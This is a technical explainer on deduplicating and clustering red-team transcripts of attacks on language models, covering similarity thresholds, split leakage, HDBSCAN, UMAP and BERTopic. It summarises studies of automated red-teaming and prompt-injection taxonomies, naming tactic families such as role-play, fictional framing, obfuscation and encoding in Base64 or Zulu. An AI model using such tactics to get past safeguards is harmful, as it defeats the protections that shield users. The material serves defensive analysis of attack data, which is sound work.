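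There is no agreed definition of high similarity, so these figures need a baseline. Golchin and Wetter compared each list with a random sample of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Matching the size matters because an item in a larger sample is more likely to have a close match. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the problems in the AdvBench-sized sample were unique. HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench, but 16% of its items were duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the problems in its GSM8K sample.

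The comparison shows that AdvBench is far more repetitive than a set of mathematics problems, but not that 0.85 is the right threshold for either. A mathematics problem usually describes a situation with its own people, objects and numbers, whereas an AdvBench item is a one-sentence command. Golchin and Wetter call their baseline lenient because nobody expects school problems to be unusual. Harmless one-sentence requests for tutorials and articles would have been a closer match to AdvBench, and might well have looked repetitive too.

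The 11% figure doesn't mean that AdvBench contains only 57 distinct requests. In a list of 260 matching pairs, for example, every item would be duplicated, but removing the repeats would still leave 260 requests.

Golchin and Wetter argue that each group of duplicates represents a single malicious intent, so testing one member is enough. Their examples are convincing, but they don't report how often reviewers would agree at each threshold. With the same encoder, Gallivanone and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.80 often merged different requests, which leaves 0.85 in doubt. Even a very high cosine similarity doesn't prove that two requests have the same intent, because short commands can differ only in the noun that names the target. Tran and colleagues give an example where two different actions by the same man reached about 0.94 with BGE-large. The audit is strong evidence that AdvBench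 repeats its wording, but weaker evidence that it repeats its intents.

Comparing the audit with *PHANTOM* also shows how much the share of near-duplicates depends on the collection. With the same encoder and a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's items have a near-duplicate, compared with 4.7% of the requests that Gallivanone and colleagues merged. The two teams may have counted slightly differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

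### Calibrating on the collection's own pairs

A team can learn which cosine similarities indicate near-duplicates in its own collection by reading a sample of pairs. It removes exact copies, computes the similarities, and sorts all pairs above a low floor, such as 0.80, into bands by score. Reviewers then compare randomly chosen pairs from each band side by side, without the score, since seeing "0.96" will incline them to call a pair near-duplicates.

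For each pair of transcripts, the reviewers decide whether reading one is enough to judge the other. They are not asked whether the two are similar, because transcripts that share a long template can carry different payloads. The exact question matters, since Tacheny's curves stopped fitting when the raters had answered a slightly different one.

Two reviewers should judge at least some of the same pairs, and the team needs a written rule for resolving disagreements. Most disagreements will probably be over near-paraphrases like those in *CREDENCE*. Limiting how many pairs come from any one template also helps, because fifty near-copies make 1,225 pairs, enough to fill the top band and make it look cleaner than it is.

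A language model can judge far more pairs than people can. The security model's developers used one to check a subset of their matches at different levels of similarity. Before using a language model this way on attack transcripts, the team should compare its answers with those of reviewers on pairs the reviewers have already judged.

In this invented example, MinHash has reduced 10,000 transcripts to 4,001, as in the previous section, and the encoder finds 6,500 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. Reviewers judge a sample from each band of cosine scores, and the team uses their answers to estimate how many pairs in the whole band are true duplicates. Precision is now the share of accepted pairs that are true duplicates, and recall is the share of true duplicates among the 6,500 pairs that the program accepts.

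| Band | Pairs | Share that are true duplicates | True duplicates | Precision if the cut is at the bottom of the band | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 98% | 392 | 98% | 23% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 600 | 80% | 480 | 87% | 52% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 26% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.90, for example, accepts the top two bands. They contain 1,000 pairs, of which 392 + 480 = 872 are true duplicates, so the precision is 872/1,000 = 87%. All four bands contain 1,672 true duplicates, so the recall is 872/1,672 = 52%.

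Choosing a threshold is hard because the lower similarity bands contain many more pairs, as they usually do. Moving the cut from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 480 correct merges and 120 wrong ones. Moving it on to 0.85 adds 600 correct merges and 900 wrong ones, so only 40% of the merges added in that second step are correct. Overall precision at 0.85 is still 59% because it includes the cleaner pairs from the higher bands.

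Sampling also adds uncertainty. If reviewers read 100 pairs from the lowest band and find five duplicates, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 2 to 11%. The band would then contain between about 90 and 450 duplicates, and the recall of a cut at 0.85 would be between 77 and 94%, even if the other bands were known exactly. Reading 400 pairs and finding the same share of duplicates would narrow the recall range to between 83 and 92%. The largest band should get the largest sample.

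The calculation also overstates recall because it ignores every pair that scores below 0.80. The 4,001 transcripts form about eight million pairs. If one in 10,000 of the pairs below 0.80 is a duplicate, there are about 800 more duplicates, and recall at a 0.85 threshold drops from 88% to 60%. A random sample would almost never find them, but reviewers have a better chance if they look at low-scoring pairs that share some other clue, such as a long run of identical words or a known source template.

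*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* describes a way to set a threshold without human labels. Its program runs four compatibility checks on pairs of functions, tries 200 similarity thresholds, and keeps the highest one that still gives the maximum number of pairs passing every check. A red team has few checks of this kind. It could require two transcripts to have the same payload, but transcripts that make the same request by different methods would pass that check, and discarding one as a duplicate would lose a method that may matter.

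### Which mistake costs more?

The table gives no best threshold until someone puts a price on the errors. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong merge and *M* the cost of a missed duplicate. If a share *p* of the pairs in a band are true duplicates, merging a typical pair from it saves *M* with probability *p* and costs *W* with probability 1 − *p*. Merging the band is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

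*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong merge is as bad as a missed duplicate, *p* has to be above 50%, and the invented team should set the threshold at 0.90. If a wrong merge is twenty times as bad, *p* has to be above 20/21, or about 95%, and the team should merge only pairs in the top band. If a missed duplicate is four times as bad as a wrong merge, *p* only has to be above 20%, and the team should lower the threshold to 0.85.

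The twenty-to-one case is the realistic one for a team that wants to save reading time, since a missed duplicate wastes only about a minute. But the formula uses an average loss for wrong merges, and the actual loss varies. Merging two differently worded requests for the same phishing email loses very little, while merging a phishing email with a request for a weapon could lose the most important transcript in the collection. The payload check from the previous section does more to prevent merges like the second than raising the threshold from 0.92 to 0.95.

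When a team divides its transcripts into training and test data for an attack detector, missing a duplicate does more harm than wrongly matching two different attacks, because copies of one attack can end up on both sides of the split. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measures the effect of this kind of leakage in a neighbouring field, where researchers turn program files into images and train classifiers to recognise families of malware. After deduplication, accuracy fell by between 5.3 and 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage, and by no measurable amount on the two with little or none.

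Deduplication also shrinks the training set, which could explain part of the fall. The researchers therefore compared each trained model's accuracy on test images with and without a near-duplicate in the training data. On the published splits of two of the datasets, accuracy was about 16 and 22 points higher for images with a near-duplicate. Part of that gap may arise because heavily copied malware is easier to recognise anyway, but the two comparisons together are good evidence that leakage inflates results.

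*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, accepts a test dataset only if at most 5% of its prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to something in the training data, measured with an MPNet encoder, and at most 5% share a run of 13 tokens with it. AdvBench shows why both tests are useful. It shared few such runs with the training data, but about 15% of its prompts had a close match in meaning. This is compatible with the 89% from the other audit because that audit looked for matches inside AdvBench.

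Deleting more prompts doesn't guarantee less leakage, so the number of deletions is a poor measure of how clean a split is. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning a set of prompts. The embedding method discarded 14.7% of the prompts and left a leakage rate of 2.5% between the splits, while SimHash discarded 6.8% and left 0.7%. This single comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

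A team can often keep every transcript and put each group of matches entirely on one side of the split. A wrong match then does almost no harm, since both transcripts stay in the data, so the threshold can be quite low. If it is too low, however, chains of matches will link most of the collection into one group, which would all have to go on the same side.

No similarity threshold removes all leakage. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found no malicious prompt that appeared in more than one of its datasets. Prompts from the same dataset were still more alike than prompts from different ones, with an average text similarity of 0.635 against 0.545. A classifier trained on part of a dataset can learn its style and do well on the rest, even if there are no duplicates. The study's solution is to hold out whole datasets for testing, which requires no threshold.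 A red team could likewise hold out all the transcripts from one attack tool or one competition.

One collection can therefore need two thresholds. The invented team might use 0.95 to decide which transcripts reviewers may skip, and 0.85 to decide which must stay on the same side of a split. The team can set both from the same judged pairs, so the second requires no extra reading. Both stop being valid when the team changes its encoder, or when a new automated attacker fills the log with a different kind of repetition.

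## How do clustering and topic-modelling tools sort the attacks?

Removing near-duplicates shrinks a collection but doesn't show what is in it. After MinHash, the invented collection still has 4,001 transcripts, most of them different wordings of about forty methods. A clustering algorithm sorts the transcripts into groups by the distances between their embeddings. Algorithms differ in whether the user must choose the number of groups and what they do with a transcript that resembles no other.

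### K-means

K-means assigns every transcript to one of *k* clusters, and the user must choose *k*. As in SemDeDup, it alternates between assigning each embedding to the nearest centre and updating the centres, until nothing changes.

Suppose that five transcripts have embeddings of only one number each, and the numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With *k* = 2 and starting centres at 0 and 3, the algorithm settles after three rounds:

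| Round | Centres | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 3 | {0, 1} and {2, 3, 10} |
| 2 | 0.5 and 5 | {0, 1, 2} and {3, 10} |
| 3 | 1 and 6.5 | {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10} |
| 4 | 1.5 and 10 | no change |

That looks sensible only because 2 was a good choice. With *k* = 3, the tightest grouping is {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {10}, which splits four evenly spaced points for no reason. If the collection also contains a second group at 100, 101, 102 and 103, and *k* is still 2, the 10 has to join the group at 0 to 3, which moves that group's centre from 1.5 to 3.2.

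K-means assigns every attack to a cluster, even one that is the only attack of its kind in a red team's collection. A reviewer may then mistake that attack for, say, another role-play prompt. K-means also needs the number of clusters in advance, and the team rarely knows how many attack families there are. It is still useful when practical needs set the number of groups, such as when dividing the reading among eight reviewers.

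### HDBSCAN, step by step

HDBSCAN finds regions where embeddings are densely packed and labels the remaining transcripts as noise, outside every cluster. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library for the algorithm, compares the dense regions to islands in a sea of noise. A stray point halfway between two islands can join them, which is the same chaining problem that affects duplicate groups. HDBSCAN reduces this risk by increasing the distance between points in sparse regions and all other points before it links any.

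It first computes each point's core distance, which is the distance to its *k*th-nearest neighbour. (This *k* has nothing to do with the number of clusters in k-means.) A small core distance means that the point is in a dense region. For the five points above and the second-nearest neighbour, the core distances are:

| Point | Two nearest neighbours | Core distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
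| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 8 |

HDBSCAN then replaces the plain distance *d*(*a*, *b*) between two points with their mutual reachability distance, the largest of the two core distances and the plain distance:

mutual reachability(*a*, *b*) = max{core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)}

The plain distance from 3 to 10 is 7. Their core distances are 2 and 8, so their mutual reachability distance is 8. The points 1 and 2, in the middle of the dense group, stay at a distance of 1.

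The next step is to build a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. In this example, one such tree links 1 to 2 (length 1), 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 (length 2 each), and 3 to 10 (length 8). A tree for the 4,001 transcripts has 4,000 links, which are easier to work with than eight million pairs.

HDBSCAN now removes the links in order of length, longest first, which splits the collection into smaller and smaller pieces. Many of these splits separate only one or two points from a large group, so the user sets a minimum cluster size. If a split produces two pieces that are both at least that large, HDBSCAN records two new clusters. If one piece is too small, its points drop out and the larger piece continues as the same cluster. The record of these splits is called the condensed tree.

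Five points are too few to show a real split, so we add a second group at −9, −8, −7 and −6 and set the minimum cluster size to 3. The core distances in the table don't change. The shortest link between the two groups, from −6 to 0, has length 6.

Removing the link of length 8 cuts off the point 10, which drops out because a single point is too small to be a cluster. Removing the link of length 6 splits the remaining eight points into two groups of four, both large enough to be clusters. Removing the links of length 2 leaves no group of three or more points, so both clusters end.

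HDBSCAN still has to decide whether to report the two small clusters or the large one that contained them. It does so by measuring how long each cluster lasts as the links get shorter. With λ = 1/distance, a cluster's stability is

Σ (λ at which the point leaves − λ at which the cluster began),

summed over the cluster's points. Each small cluster begins at λ = 1/6 and loses its four points at λ = 1/2, so its stability is 4 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1.33. The whole collection begins at λ = 0. It loses the 10 at λ = 1/8 and the other eight points at λ = 1/6, which gives 1/8 + 8/6 = 1.46. The two small clusters have a combined stability of 2.67, so HDBSCAN reports them. The 10 left before either of them began, so it is a noise point.

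Whether HDBSCAN labels a point as noise depends on the whole collection. If the second group moves from −9…−6 to −19…−16, the link between the groups has length 16 and breaks before the link to the 10 does. The 10 is then still attached to the group at 0 to 3 when that cluster begins, so HDBSCAN labels it a member, although nothing near it has changed. The cluster labels don't show how loosely the 10 belongs, but the library also reports a membership strength between 0 and 1, which for the 10 is (1/8)/(1/2) = 0.25.

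The original five points can't be split into two groups of three or more, and by default hdbscan doesn't return the whole collection as a single cluster, according to its *API Reference*. It would therefore label all five points as noise. A team that gets no clusters may have a collection with no structure, or one that contains a single attack family.

### Why tools shorten the embeddings first

HDBSCAN needs some distances between points to be clearly shorter than others. But as embeddings gain dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, as Grootendorst (2022) points out in *BERTopic*.

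Distances between random embeddings become more alike as the embeddings get longer. If every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve, the typical variation in the distance between two embeddings is 52% of the average distance when they have two entries, 32% when they have five, and under 4% when they have 384. With 384 entries, all the core distances would be nearly the same and no region would look dense. The effect is weaker in real embeddings because their entries are correlated, and some teams cluster them at full length, but the usual practice is to shorten them first.

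The usual tool for this is UMAP. It first links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them. The link to the closest neighbour has strength 1, and the other links get weaker with distance. UMAP then places the points in a space with fewer dimensions and adjusts their positions, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

UMAP usually keeps nearby transcripts close together. Grootendorst chose it over two older methods, PCA and t-SNE, because it preserves more of both the local and the large-scale structure.

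UMAP preserves density much less well. It measures the distance to each neighbour relative to the distances of that point's other neighbours, so neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get the same link strengths as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3. A tight group of near-copies and a loose family of varied attacks can therefore come out about equally dense, which is a problem because HDBSCAN uses density to find clusters. Grootendorst cites Allaoui, Kherfi and Cheriet, who found in 2020 that using UMAP first can make both k-means and HDBSCAN faster and more accurate. That makes the step reasonable, but a cluster in the shortened embeddings may not exist in the full ones.

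### Reading a two-dimensional map

Tools often display the result as a map, with one dot for each transcript and one colour for each cluster. UMAP has to reduce each embedding to two numbers for the map, which loses more information than reducing it to five or ten.

Some of the loss is unavoidable in any flat map. Suppose four attack families are all equally different from each other. A flat map can place only three points at equal distances from each other. If the four families sit at the corners of a square, opposite corners are 41% further apart than adjacent ones, so a viewer will wrongly see adjacent families as more alike. A five-dimensional map can fit up to six equally distant families.

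Another reason the gaps on a UMAP map are weak evidence is that the distance between two groups with no links between them depends largely on where UMAP first placed them and when it stopped. UMAP only pushes such groups apart, and the push fades quickly with distance. Role-play attacks may therefore be next to encoded attacks on one map and far from them on another. When UMAP uses few neighbours, it can also split a continuous range of attacks into separate groups.

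The size of an island is just as hard to interpret. UMAP evens out density, so an island's area mostly reflects how many transcripts it contains, not how varied they are. If a team skips deduplication, the 6,000 copies of one template in the invented collection could take up more of the map than all forty ordinary families combined.

A map is still useful for finding transcripts to read. If a gap on the map looks important, the team can use the full embeddings to compute the cosine similarity of some pairs of transcripts from opposite sides of it. If those pairs are about as similar as pairs from the same group of points, UMAP probably created the gap.

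### BERTopic

Topic-modelling tools add a description to each cluster. BERTopic, introduced in Grootendorst's paper, combines an encoder, UMAP and HDBSCAN, then picks out the words that distinguish each cluster. The steps are separate, so a team can replace the encoder or change the word lists without rebuilding the rest.

To choose the words, BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a weight:

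weight = tf × log(1 + *A*/*f*)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, *f* is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor is larger for words common in the cluster, and the second is smaller for words common across all clusters.

Take an invented cluster of role-play attacks in a collection where *A* is 10,000. With natural logarithms, three of its words get these weights:

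| Word | Count in the cluster | Count in all clusters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| character | 120 | 150 | 506 |
| the | 600 | 12,000 | 364 |
| please | 90 | 1,800 | 169 |

"Character" ranks first even though "the" is five times as frequent. But "the" still outranks "please", so most users remove common words like this from the lists. Grootendorst notes that they can do this after clustering, which lets the encoder read the original sentences.

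The same formula can find a cluster's characteristic words for a single month if tf is counted only in that month's transcripts, while *A* and *f* still come from the whole collection. Grootendorst suggests grouping texts by other information, such as author, in the same way. A red team could compare how attackers worded one family of attacks when targeting two different models, without clustering again.

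BERTopic can reduce the clusters to a number the user chooses by repeatedly merging the smallest cluster with the one whose words are most similar. This option is risky for a red team, because the smallest clusters may be the ones it most needs to see.

Another weakness is that BERTopic assigns each text to one topic. An attack that combines role-play with a translated payload belongs to two families, and the tool reports at most one of them. Splitting a transcript into messages helps if the attacker changes methods between messages, but not if a single message combines several methods.

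Grootendorst tested BERTopic on newsgroup posts, BBC articles and Donald Trump's tweets. One measure was coherence, which rises when a topic's top words tend to occur in the same texts. BERTopic's average coherence was 0.166 on the newsgroup posts and 0.167 on the BBC articles, compared with 0.058 and 0.014 for LDA, an older method based on word counts. Top2Vec, another tool that clusters embeddings, scored slightly higher on both when it used its own encoder. Grootendorst treats these scores as only an indication, since users disagree about what makes a good topic. The scores also come from grouping news and conversation by subject, so they give little evidence of how well BERTopic would separate methods of attack.

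*Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) applies the tool to 500 exchanges from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with equal numbers of harmless, toxic and jailbreak examples. Prakash reports several coherent clusters but did not have reviewers check them, so the article is more useful as a demonstration than as evidence. The minimum cluster size was 10 exchanges, so a type of failure that made up less than 2% of the sample could not form its own cluster. Prakash warns that small changes to this minimum, or to the number of neighbours in UMAP, can change the clusters dramatically.

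### What the settings change

The minimum cluster size sets how large a group must be to be reported. In the nine-point example, raising it from 3 to 5 leaves no clusters, because each group has only four points. With a minimum of 15, the ten transcripts of the rare family in the invented collection can't form a cluster, however similar they are. hdbscan's documentation recommends setting the minimum to the size of the smallest group the user would want to call a cluster.

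The second setting, minimum samples, decides which neighbour HDBSCAN uses for the core distance. *API Reference* counts the point itself as a neighbour, so the examples above use a value of 3 by its definition. Raising the value makes more of the collection look sparse and can eliminate small clusters. If the nine-point example uses the fourth-nearest neighbour instead of the second, that neighbour lies outside the group for each point in a group of four. The closest pair in the collection is then 0 and −6, which belong to different groups, and both clusters disappear.

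Users can make this mistake without noticing, because the library sets minimum samples equal to the minimum cluster size by default. In an example in the hdbscan documentation, doubling the minimum cluster size from 30 to 60 left only two clusters, even though some of the lost ones must have had more than 60 members. The larger value for minimum samples had turned them into noise. A team can ignore small groups but keep loose ones by raising the minimum cluster size and setting minimum samples separately, at a lower value.

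The random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. K-means uses it to pick the starting centres, and UMAP uses it while arranging the points. HDBSCAN makes no random choices, so it gives the same clusters whenever it gets the same embeddings. In BERTopic, a new seed therefore changes the result through UMAP. Changing the seed can move borderline transcripts in or out of a cluster, or merge two clusters into one. Fixing the seed lets a colleague reproduce the result, but it doesn't make the clusters any more real than those from another seed. Running the tool with several seeds shows which clusters appear each time.

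### Looking for regions where models answer harmfully

Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used clustering to find out what kinds of question led five models to give harmful answers. They put a set of harmful questions to each model and scored every answer from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless), using a model trained on human preferences. Then they embedded the questions and compared four ways of finding groups of similar questions whose answers scored low.

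The obvious method is to run HDBSCAN on all the questions and pick the clusters with the lowest median scores. This can miss a smaller group of questions that the model answers harmfully within a larger cluster. If a model answers 30 of 100 similar questions harmfully, the median answer is still harmless.

Another approach is to discard the questions that got harmless answers and cluster the rest. This can create false weak spots. If 20 of 200 similar questions get harmful answers, those 20 will look like a vulnerable region, although the model handled 90% of the questions safely.

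The researchers therefore tried including the scores in the clustering. One version adds a tenth of each answer's score to the distance between two questions. A pair at a distance of 0.10 stays there if both answers scored 0 and moves to 0.30 if both scored 1, which makes the harmful regions denser when HDBSCAN runs.

The version they preferred, homogeneity-preserving clustering, doesn't use HDBSCAN. It starts with every question in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest pair of clusters, but it refuses a merge that would mix very different scores. For clusters *C*₁ and *C*₂ with *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions, it computes

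Δ = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) Var(*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂) − *n*₁ Var(*C*₁) − *n*₂ Var(*C*₂),

where Var is the variance of the scores, and it allows the merge only if Δ is below 0.01. For two single questions, Δ is half the squared difference between their scores. They can merge only if the scores differ by less than about 0.14, however similar the questions are. The merging stops when the closest clusters are more than 0.2 apart in cosine distance, and groups of fewer than ten questions count as outliers.

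The table shows the average score of the five most harmful clusters each approach found. Lower scores mean more harmful clusters.

| Model | Cluster, then filter | Filter, then cluster | Scores added to distance | Homogeneity-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpt-instruct | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| flan-ul2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| gpt-neoxt | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| falcon | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
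| llama-2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Homogeneity-preserving clustering found the most harmful regions in four of the five models, but the comparison favours it because it builds its clusters from the same harm scores the researchers used to judge them. It also produces many more clusters than the others, and its five worst had between 15 and 26 questions on average, compared with 43 for the first approach. The median of a small group varies more by chance, so the five lowest medians out of many small clusters would be low even if the questions were grouped at random. The one result that beat it, on falcon, came from clusters with an average of only seven questions. A better test would be to write new questions like those in each cluster and see whether the model answers them harmfully too.

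Kour and colleagues also compared the clusters with their own labels for the type of harm, using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. They report that their method agreed best with the labels on every model, but in their table it scored 0.16 on flan-ul2, where the first approach scored 0.18. Its highest score was 0.33. The labels describe the subject of each question, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that the clusters follow the method of attack.

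The study's models are long out of date, but its warning about discarding failed attacks still applies. A team that clusters only its successful attacks can see which ones got through but not where the model is weakest, because that also depends on how many similar attacks failed.

### Counting clusters of successful attacks

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, clustered only the successful attacks. Their system builds each attack by combining a harmful request with a tactic, both taken from large public lists, and learns which combinations work. They ran it against Llama-3-70B in a "subtle" setting that explores widely and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has already succeeded. The system records the request and tactic used in every attack, so they could cluster each separately without first having to split the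 attacks into payload and template.

HDBSCAN, run with a minimum cluster size and minimum samples of 15, found 14 clusters of requests and 9 families of tactics in the subtle setting. The four largest tactic families were fictional framing (31%), role-play (27%), obfuscation (22%) and made-up justifications (9%). In the aggressive setting, it found 24 clusters of requests.

| | Subtle | Aggressive |
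|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests among them | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Clusters of requests | 14 | 24 |

Zymet and colleagues attribute the higher count to the larger number of successes. This is plausible because the minimum cluster size was fixed at 15. A type of request that makes up 0.5% of the successes would appear about 8 times in the first run, too few for a cluster, and about 22 times in the second. Larger groups can also split, since a type with 25 requests in the first run is too small to form two clusters, but the same share of the second run would be about 72 requests, which is enough. The researchers do describe the 24 clusters as more finely divided, with similar overall coverage of harms.

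But the aggressive run had fewer distinct requests than the subtle one. The researchers don't say whether they removed repeats before clustering. If they did, HDBSCAN had fewer points in the aggressive run, so volume can't explain the extra clusters. If they kept the repeats, each request appeared 4.3 times on average, against 1.2 in the subtle run, and 15 copies of one request would be enough to form a cluster. It's also possible that the aggressive attacker's preference for medical and health-related requests made that region denser, so that HDBSCAN could divide it more finely. Under any of these explanations, the rise from 14 to 24 clusters reflects how the attacker searched and doesn't show that the model had ten more weaknesses.

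The count also depends on a third setting, the selection epsilon, which is the distance below which HDBSCAN merges clusters. Zymet and colleagues set it to 0.25. A higher value would have given fewer clusters, and the same value would have a different effect with another encoder or after UMAP. The paper doesn't report how many requests HDBSCAN left as noise, so the 14 clusters may cover nearly all the successes or only part of them.

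To compare two runs by their number of clusters, a team should remove repeats from both and draw random samples of equal size, for example 1,000 distinct requests from each. It should then embed both samples with the same encoder, cluster them with the same settings, and report the share of requests labelled as noise beside each count. Repeating the draw several times will show how much the counts vary by chance.

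## Do clusters follow the method of an attack or its subject?

Zymet and colleagues could cluster requests and tactics separately because their attacker recorded both. Most logs contain only the text, and an embedding of that text mixes the two. For example, a log might contain two role-plays, one asking for a phishing email and the other for malware, and two made-up emergencies making the same two requests. K-means with two clusters can group these four attacks by method or by request, and a reader can't tell which from the cluster numbers.

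### The pull of the subject

Ordinary encoders place texts by meaning, so a shared subject can outweigh a shared method. Common tests of encoders also reward grouping by subject. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) lists the instructions for MTEB, a standard benchmark for encoders. The encoder has to identify the "topic or theme" in MTEB's clustering tasks on Reddit posts, Stack Exchange questions and news articles, and none of these tasks requires it to group texts by how they try to persuade.

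Embeddings may contain information about an attack's method without clustering by it. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, studied 2,144 New York Times articles labeled by topic and country. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the country with 94 to 96% accuracy, but the clusters matched the countries much less closely than that accuracy suggests. Giving extra weight to words relevant to location improved the match by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, a classifier might detect role-play in embeddings that don't cluster by it.

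Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) clustered harmful requests with no jailbreak around them and compared the result with 14 categories of cyberattack. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and k-means with 14 clusters. Nearly all the keylogging requests landed in one cluster, as did every request about password cracking and every request about privilege escalation (gaining more access to a system than one should have). The researchers take this as support for their categories.

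The evidence is weaker than the row counts make it look. Their table covers 114,912 rows, which is 126 × 912, and they applied 912 attack strategies to each request. The 912 password-cracking rows are therefore probably one request repeated 912 times, so they were very unlikely to be split between two clusters. A category can also fall entirely within a cluster that is mostly about something else. All the privilege-escalation rows are in one cluster of 27,497 rows, 90% of which belong to the malware category.

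The clusters roughly follow subject, but these requests contained no attack method that the clusters could have followed instead. Hossain and colleagues also compared the embedding of each request with that of the attack built from it. For attacks on Llama 3, the average similarity was 0.65 when the attack appended an optimised string of characters to the request, but 0.14 when it translated the request into Zulu and 0.11 when it encoded the request in Base64. This suggests that an embedding reflects the subject more strongly when the method leaves the request readable.

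### Scoring clusters against known methods

Damianakis and Psounis tested directly whether clusters of prompt injections follow the attack method. Clusters come without labels that could be checked against the correct ones, so the test needs scores for how closely two groupings of the same texts match.

Suppose a log contains eight attacks, two for each of four methods and two for each of four subjects:

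| | Phishing | Malware | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1 | 1 | | |
| False authority | | 1 | 1 | |
| Encoding | | | 1 | 1 |
| Fiction | 1 | | | 1 |

Suppose also that the clusters follow the subject exactly. The eight attacks form 28 pairs, of which four share a method, four share a cluster, and none share both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the division by method and the division by cluster agree, either by putting both attacks together or by keeping them apart. Here it is 20/28, or 71%, even though the clustering separates every pair that shares a method. All 20 pairs that count as agreement are apart in both divisions, and such pairs are common when the groups are small.

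The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance:

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs of attacks that share both a cluster and a method, and *E* is the number expected if the attacks were shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. *M* is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a method. In the example, *S* = 0, *E* = 4 × 4/28 = 0.57 and *M* = 4, so the ARI is −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

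Mutual information measures how much knowing an attack's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its method. With four equally likely methods, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing the cluster narrows the choice to two methods, which leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Dividing by 2 gives a normalised score of 0.50, which again looks decent. But the mutual information for shuffled clusters of this size would average 1.14 bits, because small groups narrow the choice by chance. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts that average from both the mutual information and the original uncertainty, which gives (1 − 1.14)/(2 − 1.14) = −0.17.

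The silhouette uses no labels. For each text, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The text's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the overall score is the average over all texts. If *a* = 0.44 and *b* = 0.50, the silhouette is 0.12, so the text is only a little closer to its own cluster than to the next one. A high silhouette shows that the clusters are well separated, but they may be separated by subject rather than by method.

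### The PIAtlas experiment

Damianakis and Psounis took 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and replaced each payload with a placeholder. They compared clusters of these templates with labels from PIAtlas, their taxonomy of how attackers construct injections. PIAtlas divides six broad mechanisms into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or giving the model a persona. A language model labelled each template with every technique it found.

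Attacks usually combine techniques, with a median of three per template. The researchers treated each distinct set of labels as one category, which gave 631 categories with about seven templates each. Categories this small inflate scores that don't correct for chance, and Damianakis and Psounis consider AMI, which does correct for it, the most informative.

They embedded the templates in three ways: with the encoder F2LLM-v2-14B and no instruction, with the same encoder and the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task," and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and no instruction. They set k-means to 33 clusters, the number of techniques in the labels. They also used HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data.

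| Embedding | Algorithm | Clusters | Noise | Silhouette | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM, no instruction | k-means | 33 | none | 0.091 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| F2LLM, with instruction | k-means | 33 | none | 0.122 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3, no instruction | k-means | 33 | none | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.261 |
| F2LLM, no instruction | HDBSCAN | 4 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| F2LLM, with instruction | HDBSCAN | 2 | 7% | 0.333 | 0.027 | 0.093 |
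| Qwen3, no instruction | HDBSCAN | 16 | 81% | 0.403 | −0.023 | 0.014 |

With k-means, the instruction raised AMI from 0.363 to 0.514, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. AMI is not an accuracy, and it could not have reached 1 here because 33 clusters can't reproduce 631 categories.

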